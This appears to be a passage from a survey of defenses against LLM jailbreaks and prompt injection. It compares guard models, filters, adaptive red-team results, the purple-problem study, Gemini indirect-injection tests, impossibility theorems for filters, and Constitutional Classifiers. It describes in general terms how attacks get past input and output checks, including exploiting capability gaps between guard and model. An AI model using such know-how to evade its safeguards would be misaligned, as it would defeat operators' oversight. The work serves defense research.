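Text added to the input causes much less delay, because a model can process all input tokens together but has to write its output one token at a time. Llama Guard raised the number of input tokens from 67 to 789 without increasing the delay. The extra input still costs money if a provider charges by the token. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the cost per request would rise by about 34% with Llama Guard and about 500% with SmoothLLM.

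The relative increase also depends on the length of the user's prompt. Goal prioritization added between 744 and 850 input tokens on every model, because it includes the same rule and examples in every request. That is more than ten times the length of an average Open Assistant query, but it would be a small addition to a request to summarize a long contract.

Some defenses appeared to save time. In-context defense reduced Mistral's average delay from 12.3 to 8.6 seconds, mainly because the answers were 30% shorter. Few of the answers were full refusals, so the short examples in the prompt may have led the model to write less. Whether the shorter answers are better depends on what the user needed.

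The token counts for the perplexity filter are hard to reconcile with its refusals. If the filter blocks 43% of the queries before the target model runs, the average output should fall by roughly 40%, but it rose by 8% to 10% on every model. The averages may leave out blocked requests, or the software may have generated answers and then discarded them. The reported counts therefore don't reflect how many tokens the filter would use in practice.

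### The same guard before and after the answer

Wang and colleagues installed the same three guard models both before and after the target model. This shows the effect of where a defense acts more clearly than comparing different methods, which can't isolate that effect. One of the guard models, GuardReasoner, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

The table shows how the results for Llama-3-8B changed when each guard checked the answer instead of the prompt. Without a guard, 23.7% of attacks succeeded on average. The last three columns are relative scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best of the thirteen configurations and 0 the worst.

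| Guard model | Attack success | Attacks passing the guard | Delay score | Memory score | False positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7% → 22.5% | 70.4% → 22.5% | 1.00 → 0.95 | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.76 → 0.95 |
| WildGuard | 14.3% → 15.8% | 35.2% → 15.8% | 0.88 → 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.46 → 0.91 |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% → 14.1% | 28.0% → 14.1% | 0.18 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.56 → 0.91 |

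Moving a guard to the answer made it slower in all three cases. Suppose the target model takes *T* seconds to answer, the guard takes *g* seconds, and a prompt check would block a share *b* of requests. If a prompt check runs first, the average time is

*g* + (1 − *b*)*T*,

while a check on the finished answer takes *T* + *g*. With *T* = 12, *g* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, the averages are 11.3 and 12.5 seconds. Some prompt checks in the experiment even had a negative extra delay on attacks, because a blocked prompt saves the whole answer. This measure rewards mistaken blocks as well, since refusing a harmless request is also quick.

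The guards produced fewer false positives when they were moved to check the model's answer. WildGuard's false positive rate on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound toxic, fell from above 10% to below 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the guard using the whole conversation. But for a single harmless question, the conversation is only that question and its answer, so seeing the answer probably matters most. The rate doesn't count harmless questions that the target model itself refuses.

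Memory use hardly changed with the guard's position, because the operator loads the same guard either way. It depends mainly on the guard's size. Wang and colleagues report that guardrails based on language models generally need more memory than those based on rules or statistics. But their perplexity filter, which they class as statistical, got the same memory score as SelfDefend because it scored prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model. Prompt Guard, a Meta classifier with 86 million parameters, needed almost no extra memory.

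SmoothLLM also needed almost no extra memory. Its delay score was a fairly good 0.82, which seems inconsistent with the sixfold delay in the other study. Running the copies in parallel may explain the better score, but it would shorten the delay without reducing the amount of computation.

Wang and colleagues rank the guardrails by the average of five scores, one for each column in the table. Prompt Guard came first even though 59.7% of attacks got past it. Using no guardrail at all would score about 0.68 by the same formula, higher than seven of the thirteen configurations, because it would get perfect scores for delay, memory and false positives. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by defining separate measures for the extra tokens, time and memory, the relative reduction in attack success, and the change in performance on ordinary tasks.

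### The same stage with different methods

Hong and colleagues tested nine defenses on eleven models with 100 harmful requests, both plainly worded and disguised by up to 20 attacks. They also used harmless multiple-choice questions and open-ended instructions. The table gives average results for six defenses on five models that the researchers ran themselves. Without a defense, 37.9% of harmful requests to these models succeeded. Changes are in percentage points. "Conditions met" is the share of an open-ended instruction's conditions that the answer satisfied.

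| Defense | Attack success | Multiple-choice accuracy | Conditions met | Refusals of open-ended tasks | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-list input filter | 7.4% | −55.2 | −73.1 | +36.1 | 5.6 |
| PrimeGuard | 6.9% | −4.0 | −11.7 | +2.3 | 23.7 |
| Word-list output filter | 2.5% | −34.0 | −56.7 | +28.8 | 9.1 |
| Backtranslation | 10.3% | −58.7 | −47.6 | +4.2 | 15.1 |
| JailGuard | 17.5% | −11.0 | −21.0 | +34.4 | 79.9 |
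| SmoothLLM | 30.5% | +1.4 | −13.0 | +3.1 | 104.4 |

The defenses in the first two rows both examine the prompt, and they reduced attack success by almost the same amount, but the word-list filter did far more damage to ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues built it as a simple baseline that removes listed words such as "bomb" and "kill", so it would remove the verb from the programmer's question about killing a child process. PrimeGuard assesses the intent and risk of a request and routes it accordingly, but it took about four times as long per run.

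Backtranslation lowered multiple-choice accuracy by almost 59 points but caused few additional refusals. In the original design, the user receives the first answer unchanged unless the target model refuses the guessed prompt, so such a large loss should come with many refusals. Hong and colleagues' software apparently returns an answer to the guessed prompt instead, and that prompt may no longer contain the answer options. Their label "prompt modification" would then fit their version, but the result can't be applied to the original design.

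SmoothLLM lowered the share of conditions met by 13 points on these models but did not reduce their multiple-choice accuracy, so an operator who tested only multiple-choice accuracy would miss most of the damage. A model can often choose the right option despite misspellings in the question, but misspellings can also make it misread an instruction and fail to follow it.

Changing the prompt can also make the system less safe. For 11.3% of the plainly worded harmful requests, the five models gave a safe answer without SmoothLLM and a harmful one with it. The rate for the word-list output filter was 1.2%. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, retokenization also raised DeepSeek's acceptance of unsafe prompts, from 18.1% to 33.2%. This risk does depend on the defense's class, because a defense that only blocks cannot turn a safe answer into a harmful one.

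A class's average can depend heavily on a single defense, even when the classes are well chosen. On six models accessed over the internet, Hong and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 9.5% for two output defenses, 9.9% for one input filter and 13.7% for two methods that transform the prompt. Without the word-list output filter, the output group would contain only JailGuard, at 16.5%, and would go from the lowest average to the highest. Hong and colleagues treat these group results as descriptive.

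Xu and colleagues record how much processing a defense needs separately from its stage. "Single-pass" defenses need one round and "iterative" ones need several. Both types occur among defenses that filter prompts and among those that filter answers. For example, the scheme classes both Llama Guard and erase-and-check as prompt filters, but Llama Guard is single-pass and erase-and-check is iterative. For an operator estimating how much computation a defense needs, the number of rounds is more useful than the stage.

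### Choosing a defense by its costs

With the threshold Zhang and colleagues used, a perplexity filter refused more than four in ten ordinary questions. A public chatbot that refused that often would be close to useless, however well it did on math problems, so their results don't support their recommendation of the filter as the safest default for general-purpose assistants. With a lenient threshold, the filter would use little compute and cause few refusals, but it would protect against little except gibberish.

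Their advice to use Llama Guard for consumer applications has better support, since it caused few extra refusals and almost no delay. However, it barely reduced how often models accepted unsafe prompts in their test. An operator who serves medical or legal users should also find out why the exam scores fell before using it. For high-risk uses, they suggest SelfDefend despite its refusals. An operator should first test the intended judge on harmless requests, because the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts ranged from 17% to 81% across the six models.

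They recommend SmoothLLM for hostile environments that can tolerate its delay. The evidence that it protects models comes from the earlier studies, which support its use mainly against gibberish strings. An operator would also pay for about six answers to every question.

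## How much protection remains when the test is designed against the defense?

Most of the attack success rates reported so far come from fixed tests. Researchers collect attack prompts, often ones that worked on the undefended model, and count how many still work with the defense in place. In adaptive tests, attackers, either people or programs, use knowledge of the defense to revise their prompts and get past it. The two kinds of test can give greatly different results. For example, Jain and colleagues' whole-prompt perplexity filter stopped almost every ordinary GCG prompt but almost none of the adapted ones.

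A defense that blocks most harmful prompts in a fixed test can still fail against an attacker who rewords a refused prompt and tries again. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested an input check called Jev on harmful prompts from two fixed collections, AdvBench and XSTest. Adding the check reduced the share of these prompts that a model answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, while refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. If each new wording had an independent 2.4% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 wordings would succeed at least once about 91% of the time.

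Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, express the difference formally. Let *A* be a way of choosing attack prompts, *D* the set of forbidden outputs and *M*′ the defended system. The defense success rate is then

Pr[*M*′(*x*) is not in *D*], for *x* drawn from *A*.

A defense should work against every attack, so its true strength is the protection it gives against the most effective one. Testing it against a single attack gives only an upper limit on that strength. Adaptive testing, which designs attacks against the specific defense, usually lowers that limit, but it can't rule out a stronger attack that the testers failed to find. Only a proof can do that, such as erase-and-check's guarantee for short adversarial strings added to a prompt.

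High average accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. Amer and colleagues suppose that an attacker makes a share *α* of all requests and gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability *σ*, and that each success causes a loss of at least *λ*. The expected loss per request is then at least *ασλ*. If 1 request in 10,000 comes from an attacker and half of those succeed, the guard fails on 50 requests in a million, so it could be right 99.995% of the time while stopping only half of the attacks.

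### One forbidden word

A jailbreak can succeed because the defense defined harm poorly or because it failed to enforce a good definition. Kim and colleagues separated these two causes by choosing an unambiguous definition. In their "purple problem", an output is forbidden if and only if it contains the word "purple", with or without a capital P.

The researchers generated 3,552 questions whose answers might include the word "purple", such as what color you get by mixing red and blue, and kept 285 for testing. They then fine-tuned three models with 7 billion parameters to avoid the word. The models avoided it on every ordinary test question, but at most 3.5% of the time when GCG strings were added. The researchers then put three input defenses in front of these models. The table shows how often the answer did not contain "purple", first for the existing GCG strings and then for the best adaptive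 attack.

| Model | Paraphrase | Perplexity filter | In-context defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% → 10.2% | 100% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Vicuna | 100% → 37.5% | 100% → 6.7% | 100% → 6.7% |
| Llama-2-chat | 99.6% → 17.9% | 100% → 24.2% | 1.8% → 0% |

Paraphrasing stopped the fixed attack almost every time, with one failure in 285 questions on one model. Under adaptive testing, it protected the models only 10% to 38% of the time.

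Input defenses are vulnerable to attacks designed against them because they act before the forbidden output exists and must rely on indirect signs of it, such as high perplexity or dependence on exact wording. Any prompt that leads to a forbidden output without being stopped by the defense is a successful attack. A perplexity filter does well on a list of GCG prompts because most of them have high perplexity, but an adaptive attacker looks for prompts that the filter misses.

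An output check can directly test whether an answer meets the definition of unsafe output. In the purple problem, which defines an output as unsafe if it contains the word "purple", a program that searches the finished answer for that word is a perfect defense, however the attacker phrases the prompt.

Training had the same weakness as the input defenses. After Kim and colleagues trained the models further on examples of GCG strings, the models resisted new strings of that kind 100% of the time, but strings made to attack the retrained models at most 8.7% of the time.

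These rates are not forecasts for a commercial chatbot. The testers had full access to the models' weights, which most attackers lack, and the models were small. But the defender's task was unusually easy, because the definition was perfect and the defended models did not have to remain useful.

### When the definition is the weak part

Real harm has no definition as exact as a single word. Even with colors, a filter for the word "purple" passes an answer that says "violet". That is correct under the rule, but it is a failure if the operator wanted to keep the color itself out of the conversation.

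The aim of alignment may also be unclear. In *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist who studies the limits of filters, says she doesn't know what it means to align AI with human values, since they "seem to be a moving target".

Kim and colleagues show how a benchmark can conceal this problem. DecodingTrust, a set of safety tests, counts an output as toxic if Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scores it above 0.5. The researchers used the same classifier and threshold as an output filter. Toxicity fell to zero on all five models, from between 32% and 92%, with no loss on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The filter removed exactly the outputs that the benchmark would have counted as toxic, so the drop to zero was guaranteed and doesn't show that Perspective API can recognize toxicity.

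The classifier that HarmBench, another safety benchmark, uses to score attacks did much worse as a filter. It rejected 64.3% of a model's answers on SQuAD and cut its score from 51.7% to 16.8%. An output check judges the answer directly instead of predicting harm from the prompt, but its accuracy is still limited by its definition of harm. Attackers can look for harmful answers that the definition misses, just as they look for prompts that an input check misses.

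### Fixed and adaptive tests on Gemini

Google DeepMind compared fixed and adaptive tests on its own model in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. In the main comparison, a user asked Gemini 2.0 to summarize a calendar event that contained a planted instruction to disclose the user's fictitious passport number. The researchers used three automated methods to write the planted instructions. In the fixed test, they developed the instructions against the undefended model, where the best from each method succeeded at least 96.8% of the time, and then tried them on the defended model. In the adaptive test, they developed the instructions with the defense in place.

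The table covers six of the eight defenses and shows the highest attack success rate that any of the three methods achieved.

| Defense | Fixed test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| In-context examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Warning after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
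| Check against the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

In self-reflection, the same model judges whether the retrieved text and its own response amount to a successful attack. This defense looked fairly effective against one attack method in the fixed test, where the attack succeeded 21.2% of the time, but the success rate rose to 66.2% in the adaptive test.

The result for the perplexity filter is odd, because knowing about a defense shouldn't make an attacker weaker. Two of the three attack methods also became weaker when adapted to paraphrasing, although the third became much stronger. Across all eight defenses and three methods, the adaptive attack equaled or beat the fixed one in 16 of 24 cases. The researchers suspect that a defended model sometimes gives an automated search poor feedback, so the search misses attacks that would work. An attacker can always use the fixed attack instead,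 so the higher of the two rates is the better estimate: 95.2% for paraphrasing, 99.8% for the perplexity filter and 66.2% for self-reflection. The researchers therefore recommend running both tests.

The last defense in the table did best. A separate model judges whether Gemini's response is plausible for the user's request, without seeing the retrieved text. Unlike in self-reflection, the judge is therefore not exposed to the attacker's words. This difference fits the earlier evidence that self-checks work better in a new context, though the judge also answers a different question in each defense. The researchers caution that the warning and the classifiers may work better on this simple task, in which the attacker needs only one extra action, than on more complicated ones.

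Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that, without adaptive tests, they would have overestimated the robustness of Gemini 2.5, which they had trained to resist planted instructions. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts, with planted instructions developed against Gemini 2.0, attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 then succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar task and 53.6% in a similar email task. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because the fixed set covered other tools and more kinds of private data.

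### Filters weaker than the model they protect

Experiments can show that a particular filter fails, but not that a better one would fail too. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether an efficient filter must exist for every model. They prove that it need not, and published a revised version of the argument as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Their theorem about input filters rests on four assumptions:

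- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter's designers can send the model prompts and observe its answers, but the filter can't use the model's weights or internal activity.
- There are many different harmless prompts, and the filter must accept most of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that someone can lock quickly but that nobody can open without a long computation, even with many computers working at once.

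Cryptographers have proposed several such puzzles, whose security rests on unproven but widely studied assumptions. In the proof, the model has enough time to solve a puzzle, but the filter does not. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), if the model computes for *t* steps, the filter gets *t*^*ε* steps, where *ε* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For example, if *t* is a trillion and *ε* is 0.5, the filter gets a million steps.

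Under these assumptions, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it such that no fast filter can tell those prompts from harmless ones. Suppose the filter blocks a share *f* of the harmless prompts and a share *d* of the harmful ones. The theorem implies that

*d* ≈ *f*.

A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts would therefore catch only about 1% of these attacks. To catch nearly all of them, it would have to block nearly all harmless prompts too.

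Ball and colleagues also prove that a harmful instruction can survive a filter that edits the prompt if there is a watermark, a hidden signal in a text, that survives the only kinds of edits the filter makes. Nobody has yet built a watermark that provably survives every edit that preserves meaning, so the result doesn't show that every form of paraphrasing can be defeated.

Their theorem about output filters covers even a filter that computes for longer than the model, but it applies only to harm that is itself hard to recognize. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize in an output, and "purple" is such a case.

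### What the theorems leave possible

The theorems prove that some model defeats every fast filter, not that every model does. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks. In the 2026 version, they add that an outside body that imposes a filter without access to the weights needs one that works for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against relying on filters alone to regulate unknown models, but it is weaker when an operator needs a filter for one known model. Quanta Magazine therefore overstates the results when it concludes that they should hold for any filter-based system.

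Their experiments used no time-lock puzzles, so they don't test the theorem, but they do show that the gap in resources matters in practice. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 existing jailbreak prompts. When the researchers exploited the capability gap between the guard and the larger models, that share rose to 66–88%.

An operator could close the gap with a guard as powerful as the target model. This would roughly double the computation, and the operator would also have to make sure the guard was safe. The operator could instead read the target model's internal activity, though this is not a meta-defense. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external guards are the best available defense for someone without access to a model's internals, but that they miss the rich evidence those internals contain.

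Amer and colleagues come closest to a published reply, but they don't dispute the result. Their theorem doesn't limit how much computation a perfect guard might need, and they cite Ball and colleagues as showing that an efficient filter may not exist even when a perfect one does.

They also identify a case in which a monitor can still enforce a policy perfectly, which is when the policy forbids specified actions and the monitor can observe every action and stop it before it takes effect. For example, the operator of a calendar assistant could forbid changes to events while the assistant handles a request for a summary. The monitor would block any such change regardless of what text led the model to attempt it, so it wouldn't need to detect the planted instruction. But the operator would have to list the forbidden actions in advance, and the monitor couldn't detect a misleading summary.

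## What is gained by combining stages?

An attack on a system with several checks has to get past all of them. Suppose one check misses 20% of attacks, another misses 30%, and the system blocks a request if either flags it. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of attacks. But if every attack that the better check misses also gets past the other, the pair misses 20%, the same as the better check alone.

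Combining two checks helps to the extent that each catches attacks the other misses. The same is true when a model checks its own answers. An operator who tests each check separately does not learn how many attacks get past both.

False positives accumulate when checks are combined. If the two checks wrongly flag 1% and 2% of harmless requests, the pair flags 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98% when their errors are independent and 2% when they overlap completely. Overlap therefore greatly reduces this pair's protection but prevents few false alarms. A fair comparison would also include the better check alone, with its threshold tightened until it flags 3% of harmless requests, since that would catch more attacks without a second check.

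The operator can instead block a request only if both checks flag it. If the checks' errors are independent, the false positive rate falls to 0.02%, but the pair misses 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% of attacks. This rule is useful when one check needs little compute and misses very few attacks, because the more compute-intensive check then runs only on requests the first one flags.

### Why checks fail together

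Checks are more likely to fail on different attacks if they examine different text or judge it in different ways. A perplexity filter can catch a gibberish string that a guard model misses, and the guard model can catch a readable request that the filter passes. A disguised prompt may get past an input check but lead to a plainly harmful answer, which an output check can catch. Adding a second guard model helps less if it checks the same prompt as the first and was trained on similar examples, because the two are more likely to miss the same attacks.

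Some attacks are also stronger than others. Wang and colleagues did not test combinations of guardrails, but each guardrail they tested was combined with the target model's own refusals. Without a guardrail, 23.7% of attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded on average, and 28.0% of attack prompts got past GuardReasoner when it checked prompts. If those failures were independent, 6.6% of attacks would have succeeded against both, but the actual rate was 13.5%.

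Most of the gap comes from X-Teaming, an attack spread over several turns of conversation. It succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail, and 96% of its attempts got past GuardReasoner. Multiplying the two failure rates for each of the nine attacks and then averaging the results predicts a success rate of 12.4%, close to the real one. The guard and the model failed almost independently within each kind of attack, but X-Teaming usually defeated both. Multiplying failure rates averaged over easy and hard attacks therefore makes a combination of defenses look safer than it is.

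An output guard can also duplicate the target model's refusals. Wang and colleagues suggest this is one reason GuardReasoner did slightly worse overall when it checked answers, even though fewer attacks got past it.

### How CASCADE tested combinations

CASCADE, Luo and Han's testing procedure, covers combinations of defenses within and across three stages: input guards, input modification and output guards. They started with 15 defenses and 19 attacks, then narrowed both lists in steps because testing every combination would have been impractical.

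They first grouped similar attacks and gave every attack in a group the same number of attempts per harmful goal, from 5 to 80 depending on the group. A goal counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. An attack with many variants therefore repeated each variant fewer times, and could not look stronger just because it had more attempts. In every attack, the attacker controlled a single user prompt and had no access to the model's internals. Five attacks went on to the next step with the same number of attempts.

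Luo and Han then measured how each defense, and each combination within a stage, affected answer quality on AlpacaEval. They kept up to four combinations of each size with the smallest losses in quality, which eliminated SmoothLLM. They tested the remaining defenses and combinations on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 with 100 harmful goals, then combined the preferred defenses from different stages.

The table shows some of the results. The reduction in attack success is relative to the undefended models and averaged over the five attacks. The change in quality is also relative, but comes from three other models. "Guard size" is the total number of parameters in the added models.

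| Defenses | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Guard size | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% | 0 | −0.51 s |
| Input: Prompt Guard 2, GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 82.3% | −7.0% | 20.1 billion | +0.23 s |
| Input: Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s |
| Input: all three of these guards | 94.2% | −9.9% | 27.1 billion | +0.27 s |
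| Output: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 83.7% | −7.4% | 15.0 billion | +0.13 s |
| Self-reminder, then the output pair | 83.7% | −9.2% | 15.0 billion | −0.35 s |
| Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, then the output pair | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | +0.48 s |
| The same input pair, self-reminder, then the output pair and GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | +2.16 s |

### What helped and what didn't

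Guarding both the prompt and the answer reduced attack success by 94.6%, compared with 82.3% and 83.7% for the two pairs alone. By this measure, combining the pairs stopped about two thirds of the attacks that got past either one alone. Quality hardly fell further, apparently because the guards flagged many of the same harmless requests. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, adding Llama Guard 3 to WildGuard did not change the quality score.

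However, covering two stages may not be the main reason for the improvement. Three guards that all read the prompt achieved 94.2% with fewer parameters and less delay, though they reduced answer quality by about two points more. The number and choice of guards seem to have mattered at least as much as the stage at which they ran.

The benefit of combining the input and output pairs depends on the attack. DSN, which adds optimized strings to the prompt, succeeded against Vicuna on 16 of 100 goals with the input pair, 7 with the output pair, and none with both. SequentialBreak, which places the request inside a template, succeeded on 19 with the input pair, 56 with the output pair, and 20 with both, so adding the output guards to the input pair gave no benefit.

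The self-reminder did not improve the output pair's average either, and it made answers worse. Adding it to the input pair, however, raised the reduction in attack success from 82.3% to 85.6%. In-context defense followed by a self-reminder reduced attack success by 30.5%, but the reverse order reduced it by only 21.9%. Luo and Han acknowledge that defenses may interact in this way, and that choosing the best defense at each stage can miss a good combination of individually weaker ones.

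One result makes small differences in the table hard to trust. The input pair alone stopped two of the five attacks completely on both models, but after Luo and Han added the output pair, the same attacks succeeded on between 1% and 3% of the goals. Adding a guard that can only block should never let more attacks succeed. Luo and Han don't explain the increase, and an error in the software or scoring seems possible.

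### Newer models and a misleading average

Luo and Han repeated the attacks on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two small models from a newer generation, using 200 harmful goals from HarmBench. On GPT-5.4-mini, the four guards at two stages reduced attack success by 92.3% on average, while the small pair of input guards, Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, reduced it by 90.4%. An operator might conclude that the larger system is barely worth running.

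Five attacks on 200 goals make 1,000 combinations, of which 3 succeeded against the four guards and 44 against the small pair. The average reduction hides this difference because it gives every attack equal weight. DSN broke only four goals (2%) without a defense, so the one it still broke against the four guards limits its reduction to 75%. ReNeLLM, an attack that uses a language model to write its prompts, broke 52% of the goals without a defense and still broke 21.5% against the small pair.

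The better protection also caused more refusals. On GPT-5.4-mini, the four guards rejected 8.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, the small pair rejected 1.2%, and the undefended model rejected none. Luo and Han describe the wrongly rejected prompts as extreme borderline cases, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card, but these may seem less extreme to an operator whose users write fiction.

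CASCADE is a fixed test, since Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success on undefended models. They also left out the strongest commercial models, partly because attacks almost never succeeded on them in trial runs and partly because providers may vary their safeguards by account. A provider might, for example, apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated policy violations. The same prompt can then be tested against different defenses in different runs, and a published attack success rate may hold only for the kind of account the researchers used.

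### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic designed to work together from the start. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed help with nearly every question in a dangerous field. The main concern is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where an amateur would need correct answers to many questions in a row.

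The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. On chemistry, for example, it permits explanations of how household chemicals behave and forbids help with acquiring restricted ones. Anthropic turns the list into training data as follows:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes accidental refusals.
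3. Software produces variations of the remaining examples, such as translations, paraphrases and versions with known jailbreaks.
4. A language model invents further attacks, and the developers add a large collection of harmless text to limit false positives.

If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new examples. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because the classifiers learn from them what to allow.

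The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. Let *y* be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let *p*ₜ be the estimate after *t* of *T* tokens. Training minimizes

*λL* + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), summed from *t* = 1 to *T*.

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is −log *p*ₜ if the answer is harmful and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) if it is harmless, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. *L* is the usual next-token prediction loss, which stabilizes training, and *λ* is its weight. Because the sum includes the earliest tokens, the classifier learns to raise its estimate for a harmful answer before the harm appears. If an estimate exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer.

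The two classifiers compensate for each other's weaknesses. Anthropic trains the input classifier to block prompts that ask for an answer the output classifier could not interpret alone. This divides the work more deliberately than using two general-purpose classifiers would.

### Two versions, two kinds of evidence

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version with human red-teamers, people who try to break a system to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten dangerous questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to an unguarded model's.

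Researchers traced one apparently successful attack to an error in the surrounding software, which released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A combined defense can therefore fail because of how its stages are connected, even if every classifier works.

The early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version, with smaller classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, while the model alone refused 14%. It raised refusals on real Claude traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7%. These increases are often quoted beside the thousands of hours of human testing, which were done on the early version. The 2025 experiments did not show that a single version could both withstand the red-teamers and avoid refusing too many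 harmless requests.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

In later testing, some attacks got past the two classifiers, including some whose answers seemed harmless without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced them with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt, then checks the answer together with the prompt as the answer is generated. They also built a version that needs less compute and uses two classifiers in sequence.

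Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. The table shows the number of attacks that obtained answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and the compute used relative to the exchange classifier.

| System | Attacks found | Queries | Attacks per million queries | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 67% |
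| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 100% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 19% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the attack rate of the separate classifiers, but the difference is uncertain because only two attacks were found against it. If the two systems were equally easy to break, and the 15 attacks against them were independent discoveries, the exchange classifier would have at most two of them about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also took longer to break. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

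If the improvement is real, giving a check more context may be better than adding another check. Two classifiers that each read half of an exchange can both pass something that a single classifier would flag after reading all of it.

The two classifiers in sequence use the rule that blocks only when both flag an exchange. The smaller one reads everything and costs about a third as much to run as the larger one, which reads only the exchanges that the smaller one flags. If the larger classifier costs *c* per exchange and reads a share *e* of them, the average cost is

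*c*/3 + *ec*.

About 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier, so the average computation was roughly 0.43*c*. The rest of the fivefold saving in the table came from newer models and more efficient software. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, because attacks that the smaller classifier misses never reach the larger one. The many false alarms at this stage require some extra computation but don't cause refusals.

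The red-teamers in the bounty program found no attack that made the system answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty results therefore describe what a particular group achieved under particular incentives, and those incentives changed between the tests.

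### Signals from inside the model

The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the cost of the two-classifier system, because it had to read everything. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the target model has already computed. If *ψ*ₜ is the list of internal activations at token *t*, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

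*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*),

where training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The calculation is a weighted sum, so it costs almost nothing beside running another language model.

A probe that scores each token separately can react to a single odd one. During training, the researchers therefore average the score inside the parentheses over several neighboring tokens. Suppose 15 tokens score −2 each and one scores +8. The +8 token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of −1.4 gives about 20%. The researchers also weight the training toward the tokens that reveal the harm. Unlike the 2025 output classifier, the probe can give the opening of an answer a low probability of harm even if the rest turns out to be dangerous.

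The final system screens every exchange with a probe, then checks the suspicious ones with both a probe and an external classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two seem to detect partly different signs of harm, which is when a second check adds most. The system uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, it had the lowest rate of successful attacks of all the systems they tested, and no attack got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's.

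Anthropic reported these results about its own product, and other groups can't easily repeat them without the same access. The system is also only partly a meta-defense, because the external classifier meets the definition but the probes read the target model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues' theorem about input filters therefore doesn't apply to the probes, though they may still miss some attacks.
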